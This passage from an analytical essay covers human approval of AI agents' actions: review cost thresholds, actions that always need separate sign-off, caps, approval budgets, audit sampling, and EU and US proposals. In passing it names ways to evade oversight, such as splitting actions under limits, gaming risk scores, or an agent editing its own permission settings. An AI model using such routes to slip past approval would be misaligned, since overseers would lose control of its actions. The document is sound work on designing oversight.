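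Suppose one proposed action in 10,000 is harmful, a separate review raises the chance of catching a harmful action by 0.5, and each review takes $5 of an official's time. The review then pays for itself if the harmful action would cost more than $5 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.5), or $100,000. An agency with these numbers would review payments above $100,000 individually and handle the rest in batches or under standing rules.

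The value of d can be very small, because it counts only the improvement over the checks an action would get anyway. In Anthropic's test, adding the human testers' decisions to the automated reviewer's would have stopped only six more of the 1,053 dangerous commands. That makes d about 0.0057 and would raise the break-even loss to almost $8.8 million. A careful official would add more than those testers did, so the same money is probably better spent on a few slow reviews than on many quick ones.

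Reviewers also refuse some good actions. If they refuse 1 percent of them, and each is worth $200, every review costs another $2 on average and the break-even loss rises to $140,000.

The hardest number to estimate is p. An agency that has examined 10,000 actions and found nothing wrong can be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 3 in 10,000. If p were that high, the break-even loss would be about $33,000 instead of $100,000.

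### Where the cost rule fails

US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. At that value, a $5 review is worthwhile whenever the chance of wrongly killing someone is above about one in 1.3 million. The arrest of an opposition leader or the cancellation of an election has no agreed price, and setting one is much harder. Part of the loss is the public's ability to find and correct the government's other mistakes, and the officials who would set the price may be the ones who gain from the action.

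The chance of harm also changes when people try to avoid review. A thief who learns that nobody separately reviews payments under $100,000 will send a bill for $95,000. The agency's estimate of one in 10,000 came from ordinary bills, and bills just below the limit may be fraudulent much more often. If one in 100 of them is fraudulent, the break-even loss falls to $1,000, but the agency will probably discover the higher fraud rate only after losing money.

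Random reviews of bills below the limit help because a thief can't know which ones someone will read. They help much less against a person who needs to succeed only once, such as an official who wants a judge's phone records the week before a ruling. To guard against cases like that, the institution has to name some kinds of action in advance and decide on each such action separately, however unlikely harm seems.

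### Actions that always need a separate decision

#### Serious and irreversible acts

If an agency can undo an action, it can find out that its estimate of the odds is wrong without losing much. Otherwise it finds out only by taking the full loss, which is a reason to decide on each irreversible action separately even when the estimated odds are good.

Almost every action is irreversible in a strict sense, since even an email can't be unsent. A rule requiring separate approval for irreversible actions therefore has to cover only those that could cause serious harm, and someone has to judge what is serious. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, as when a dam operator has minutes to open a spillway before the water overtops the dam. An emergency like that needs a standing rule that people wrote and tested beforehand.

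Institutions can often reduce the number of actions that need their own approval by making them reversible for a time. If software keeps deleted records for 30 days, an agent can delete them under a standing rule, and people need to approve only the final erasure. A one-day hold on large payments works the same way.

#### Force and coercion against people

Actions that need their own approval include killing, injuring, detaining or deporting people, searching their homes and cutting off income they live on. The people who would be harmed are usually absent when officials decide, so officials are likely to underestimate the harm. The reasons to refuse also tend to be specific to the individual, such as a man sharing his name with a fraud suspect.

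Police forces and benefit offices make such decisions in large numbers, and an extra approval could delay help for a victim. But in most countries a person already decides on each arrest, and a judge decides on most home searches, so requiring a separate decision mainly prevents automation from removing a step that already exists. Automatic defenses against incoming missiles can reasonably be exempt because they destroy objects, not people. Small penalties that are easy to appeal, such as parking fines, can also be exempt.

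Even when each action needs its own approval, approvers may miss unfairness in the choice of whom to investigate. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) imagines a system that combines purchased data, security camera footage and information people have already given the government, such as mortgage applications. It identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could use it to examine its opponents closely and ignore its allies. Each prosecution might look justified to the person approving it, so someone also has to review the overall pattern, including whom the system left alone.

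#### Courts, legislatures and elections

A country corrects its government's mistakes through courts, legislatures and elections, so an attack on them can remove the means of reversing the attack. Examples include cutting off a parliament's network access, freezing a court's budget or deleting voters from the rolls. These acts are rare in ordinary times, so past records are little help in estimating how likely they are.

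Election offices and court clerks also do a lot of routine work. If every change to a voter's address needed several approvals, registration would stall. US voting law handles this by distinguishing bulk from individual changes. The National Voter Registration Act bars states from systematically removing ineligible voters in the 90 days before a federal election, but a state may still remove a voter who has died or who asks to come off the list.

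Even this distinction leads to disputes. In 2024 Virginia argued that its removals of people from the voter rolls were individual because they relied on each person's own answers at the motor vehicle department. Two lower courts disagreed, and the Supreme Court let the removals continue without explaining why.

Who approves matters as much here as the unit of approval. If every approver works for the president, five signatures on an order against the legislature may reflect only the president's wishes. At least one approver should come from the institution the action would affect, or from a court.

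#### The approval rules and the approvers

Changes to the approval process need their own approval, because whoever can rewrite a rule, replace an approver or edit the software that counts signatures can then authorize any later action.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a research platform for running large scientific computations. Its AI agents may edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without asking, but they always need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because an agent could otherwise change its own permission settings.

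People leave, fall ill and change jobs, so a strict procedure for replacing approvers could leave an institution without a quorum unless it names substitutes in advance. Strictness would also make bad rules harder to fix, which is a reason to make rules easier to tighten than to loosen.

### Limits for everything else

Most actions fall outside the four classes, and batches and standing rules can cover them if the permissions have limits.

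A rule's end date should depend on how quickly the facts behind it change. The rule should expire on that date unless approvers decide to renew it after seeing how often agents used it and for what. Otherwise, people renew it out of habit. The date has to limit when the action can be carried out as well as when it can be signed, or approvals signed earlier will remain usable after the date, as they did at the Drift exchange.

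Caps on the number of actions and their total effect limit the damage from a rule that turns out to be wrong. Splitting a large action into smaller ones doesn't get around a cap on total effect, since ten payments of $4,000 use up as much of it as one payment of $40,000. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to undo, and when the scores add up to the commander's limit, the agent must pause until a person authorizes it to continue. In a hypothetical example, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5, and the group has a budget of 25. If every action scored 0.1, one drone could take 50 actions before pausing, but all eight together could take only 250, not the 400 their individual budgets would allow.

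The result depends on who sets the scores. Consider the 500 account changes that gave one official control of a network. If someone scored each change at 0.01, a budget of 5 would not run out until the last change.

*Bounded Institutions* (Listokin, 2014) examines when a numerical limit works better than other guidance. Its main example is Congress giving the National Science Foundation a fixed budget. Congress can't judge research proposals, but it has a rough idea of how many are worth funding. The foundation can rank them well, but it may value science more than Congress does and fund too many. A fixed budget lets the foundation pick the best proposals while limiting how many it funds. Limits work well when there are many similar cases, the decision-maker is biased, and the relevant qualities are hard to define in a rule. They work badly when cases are few or irregular, as in disaster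 relief, where a fixed budget can run out during a hurricane.

Any approver should be able to pull an item out of a batch and send it for separate review, as many assemblies allow for items on their own agendas. This only delays the item, so one stubborn approver can't use it to veto anything. But if someone pulled out all 180 items in a day's batches, reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take an approver 45 hours. Asking for a one-sentence reason for each item discourages this and helps the other approvers know what to look for.

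Approvals should lapse when the facts behind them change. If two officials approve a script and the agent then edits it, the software can detect the edit and request approval again. For facts outside the script, the approval can list what it depends on, such as a building's use or a person's debt, and a program can check each fact just before the action. These checks need some tolerance, so that a purchase doesn't need a new approval when the price rises by a cent.

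Widening a rule should take more approvers than narrowing it. With five approvers, one might be enough to suspend a rule for three days, two to narrow it and four to widen it. In the earlier invented example, requiring four of five approvals let through far fewer harmful actions than requiring two of five. A change narrows a rule only if the new version allows nothing that the old one prohibited, so a proposal that halves a spending limit but adds ten new suppliers widens the rule. Adding a sixth approver when any two signatures are enough also widens it, because the requester has one more person to ask.

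This arrangement can gradually block useful work if cautious approvers keep narrowing rules that take four approvers to restore. A partial fix is to let a suspension made by one person expire unless a second approver confirms it.

### A fixed budget of yeses

An agent or official who asks for permission often knows better than the approver which requests matter most. But if the approver asks how urgent each request is, the requester can call them all urgent without penalty.

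Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007) proves that linking many decisions can remove the temptation to exaggerate how much one cares. In its first example, two people choose between two options. Each person prefers one option either strongly (worth 2) or weakly (worth 1), and all four possible preferences are equally likely. When the two disagree, both would do better in the long run if the person who cared more got their way. A single vote can't achieve this because each would claim to care strongly, so they end up flipping a coin.

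Now suppose they face two such decisions and may each call only one of them important. Anyone who marks the less important decision can't mark the one they care about more. With more decisions, Jackson and Sonnenschein require each person to report each of the four preferences for exactly a quarter of the decisions. Swapping a strong preference with a weak one would only make that person more likely to win where they care less and lose where they care more.

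Real preferences rarely divide into exact quarters, so people must misreport some of them to stay within the budget. The share they must misreport shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions, so it is on the order of a tenth for 100 decisions and a hundredth for 10,000. The budget is therefore more accurate at large volumes, which exhaust approvers who read every request. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) later corrected a technical bound in the paper, but the main result still holds.

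An institution could use the same idea for approvals. Suppose an office's agents propose 1,000 purchases a month that no standing rule covers, and experience suggests that about 100 are worth making. The approvers give the office 100 approvals a month. If the office uses one on a pointless purchase, it has one fewer for useful purchases, so it has a reason to request only those it values most.

The theorem assumes that the decisions are independent, that their benefits add up, and that the institution knows how often each kind of request occurs. If a flood makes 300 purchases worthwhile, a budget of 100 blocks 200 good ones. *Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) measures how much a wrong estimate of these frequencies can hurt and finds that, without payments between the parties, no other mechanism has a better error guarantee than quotas.

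A more serious limit is that the budget shows only what the requester wants. Listokin's argument also assumes that the foundation ranks projects as Congress would, but an official who wants to spy on a rival will use the first approval for that. A budget can therefore restrain requesters who ask for too much, but it gives no protection in the four classes that always need a separate decision. It should also belong to the office rather than to each agent, because an official who could get ten more budgets by starting ten more agents would have no reason to choose carefully.

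### What later sampling can find

People can check a random sample of actions after agents carry them out. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions under a standing rule and an auditor examines 500 of them. The chance of finding a problem depends on how many of the 10,000 actions are bad. The last column assumes that the auditor recognizes a bad action only half the time.

| Bad actions among 10,000 | Chance of finding at least one | If the auditor misses half |
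|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 30 | 79% | 53% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% |

Sampling is therefore good at detecting a faulty rule or an agent that repeats the same mistake, but poor at finding a single bad action. An auditor would have to examine 9,500 of 10,000 actions to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Even if a sample of 500 is clean, as many as 60 of the 10,000 actions could still be bad.

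The same arithmetic applies to cheating. If each action has a 5 percent chance of inspection, a clerk who steals a little every day has about an even chance of having a theft inspected within 14 days, while an official who needs only one illegal search has a 95 percent chance of avoiding inspection. Sampling can replace separate approval when harm comes from repetition, but it is nearly useless when a single act can do the harm.

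Auditors can improve their odds of finding a bad action by concentrating on risky ones. Suppose they can check 500 of 10,000 actions, and they choose 300 from the 600 riskiest and 200 from the rest. If there is one bad action, with a 50 percent chance of being among the 600 riskiest, they have a 26 percent chance of finding it, compared with 5 percent if they choose all 500 at random. Checking some of the other actions is still worthwhile because someone will learn which actions look risky and could hide a bad one among the rest.

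Nobody who proposed or approved the actions should pick the sample, and the agents shouldn't be able to predict it. Errors found in the sample should also have consequences. If one serious error suspends the rule until the approvers have looked at it, sampling can prevent later bad actions even though it came too late to prevent the first.

### Laws and proposals that fix the unit

A few laws, proposals and products already specify what a single yes may cover.

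| Rule | What one yes covers | Who says yes | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(3) | One police use of live facial recognition | A court or independent authority | Urgent cases, with a request within 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | One identification | Two trained people | Police, migration, border and asylum systems, where the law allows |
| O'Keefe's proposal | One AI system for a sensitive use | Congress | Testing, and less risky kinds of AI |
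| Runtime limits on military AI | One high-stakes action | A person with authority | Low-stakes, reversible actions |
| Pegasus AI Studio | One workflow submission | The user | None for submissions |

#### The European Union

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Even for these, Article 5(3) requires prior authorization for each use. In an urgent case, police may start first but must request authorization within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results.

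"Each use" means a deployment with limits on time, place and the person sought. One authorization can therefore cover scanning the faces of everyone who walks through a train station that day. The court can weigh the reasons for looking for the suspect, but it can't know which commuters the software will mistake for him.

Article 14(5) covers that later decision. Before anyone acts on an identification by a remote biometric system, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify it. The requirement doesn't apply to systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as passport gates. Together, the two articles would require a court's decision before the search and verification by at least two people before each action based on the result, which is close to the layered approval that the fraud-suspension order needed.

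The main exception to the two-person check weakens it considerably, because it covers areas where a mistaken identification is especially likely to end in detention. EU or national lawmakers can drop the check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The act's preamble also says that the system's operator may be one of the two people and that recording their verifications in a log could be enough, so the log might show two approvals but not whether either person looked carefully.

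Article 14(5) doesn't apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July moved them to December 2, 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

#### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe wants Congress to prohibit AI in certain "Protected Use Cases" unless lawmakers have approved the particular system. He suggests including criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, domestic military deployments and prosecutions. The president would submit a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and its authorized users and purposes, and Congress would approve it by ordinary legislation. The approval could expire on a set date, require regular reports and become void if the government ignored a safeguard. It could also list which later changes are allowed, such as security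 fixes, and which are not. Officials who willfully broke the prohibition and vendors who willfully helped them would face civil and criminal penalties.

His argument starts from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate can't vet every government employee, so it concentrates on those at the top. If a few AI systems do most of a department's work, their design matters at least as much as the choice of department head. Congress can't write rules for every design decision in advance, but it can judge a specific system presented to it.

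O'Keefe thinks the strongest objection is that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical expertise, so the requirement could cripple the government. He proposes a new office of experts for Congress, with separate staff for each party, though he doubts that resources alone would get Congress to act. He still thinks automating the executive branch without more aggressive oversight would be disastrous.

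A system that Congress approved might then take millions of actions, so the approval would be a standing pre-authorization with unusually careful conditions. It would settle who may use which system for what, but not which individual searches or arrests need a person's decision. Requiring approval is still valuable because the system stays off if Congress does nothing, whereas under most current arrangements an agency can deploy a system unless someone stops it.

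#### Limits that software enforces

Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that US policy requires human judgment over autonomous weapons but provides no mechanism to guarantee it. He proposes putting the permission check outside the AI model, where an enemy who manipulates the model's inputs can't reach it the same way. The system could collect sensor data or reposition by itself, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a limited time for authorization and abort if none arrived. It would also hand over to a person when its inputs became less trustworthy.

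Aborting by default is right for a strike on a building, which can usually wait, but wrong for a ship's missile defense, where doing nothing may sink the ship. Oktenli also warns about sequences of actions that each look harmless, so a hard limit on single actions must be combined with caps on totals.

On the scientific platform, an agent must always ask before submitting a workflow, which is a set of linked computing jobs, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. One approval can cover hundreds of jobs, and one of the platform's test workflows had 350. This seems reasonable because the user is approving a single computation, and the reasons to refuse, such as cost or a wrong setting, usually apply to all of it. Thareja and colleagues say they will not let agents submit work unattended until evidence shows that the agents do so reliably without correction. To gather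 that evidence, they have started recording what happens after failed runs, but they had no user feedback to evaluate when they wrote, and most users so far have been developers and collaborators.

### One agency's day

Suppose AI agents at a benefits agency propose 10,000 actions in a day, and two officials must approve any that need a signature. The agency sorts the actions into three groups.

| Treatment | Examples | Actions | Time for each | Time per approver |
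|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped standing rules | Reminder letters, address changes, payments under $2,000 | 9,800 | None that day | None |
| Batches | Larger payments, contract renewals | 180 | 1 minute | 3 hours |
| Separate review | Stopping someone's benefits, erasing records, changing a rule | 20 | 15 minutes | 5 hours |

The two approvers work eight hours each, 16 hours in total. The 20 most serious actions get 15 minutes of attention each, instead of the one minute they would get if the approvers spent a minute on every action, and 9,800 others get none before they happen.

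The cost rule supports the long reviews. A 15-minute review by two officials who each cost $60 an hour costs $30. If one proposed benefit cutoff in 100 is mistaken and the review raises the chance of catching the mistake by 50 percentage points, the review pays for itself when a mistake costs more than $6,000. Some families would lose at least that much in several months of missed income, before counting the cost of an eviction.

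The two approvers have no time left to write rules or audit the 9,800 automatic actions. Checking 5 percent of those, 490 actions, at a minute each would take a third official just over eight hours. The schedule also leaves no room for a busy day. If the agents propose 60 benefit cutoffs one day instead of about 20, reviewing them properly would take each approver 15 hours. The agency can delay the extra cases, bring in more approvers or cut each review to five minutes. Delay is the safest option because families keep receiving money in the meantime. It should be the written default, so that a backlog doesn't lead to five-minute reviews without anyone deciding on them.

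### Who sorts the actions

In this schedule, whoever sorts the actions has more influence than the approvers, because the approvers never see anything that goes to the first group. Neither the agent that proposes an action nor the official who wants it done should decide which group it belongs to.

Sorting mistakes in either direction cause problems. Suppose the sorter puts 5 percent of the serious actions under the standing rules. One serious action a day then goes ahead without review, about 250 in a working year, and a 5 percent sample would include only 12 or 13. If the sorter instead sends 1 percent of the 9,800 routine actions to separate review, each approver gets 98 extra cases, which is more than 24 hours of work a day. An agency with that backlog will be tempted to make the sorter less cautious, and serious actions will then go ahead without review.

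Giving doubtful items a one-minute look first eases this problem. The 98 false alarms would then take each approver about an hour and 40 minutes, and only items that still look serious would need 15 minutes.

Simple written rules should identify the four classes wherever possible. Software can recognize any change to the voter roll or the list of approvers without judging anyone's intentions. The order of the rules also matters. Huang and Zhou describe a gate that first blocks prohibited actions, then lets low-risk ones through and sends everything else to a person. No permission can override the prohibitions because they come first, and an action nobody anticipated goes to a person by default.

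A model can help with cases that written rules miss, provided it can only move an action to a stricter group. Its mistakes can then cause delays but never remove a safeguard. Suppose there are 20 serious actions a day and a sorter misses 5 percent of them, or one a day. If a second, independently built sorter with the same miss rate could also move actions to a stricter group, both would miss the same serious action only about once every 20 working days. False alarms would roughly double, and the gain would be smaller if both sorters had learned from similar data.

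The sorter's settings are approval rules because they determine which actions people will see. Raising the limit for automatic payments from $2,000 to $5,000, or retraining the model that flags risky actions, therefore needs a separate decision and the higher quorum for widening a rule, even if the change arrives as a routine software update.
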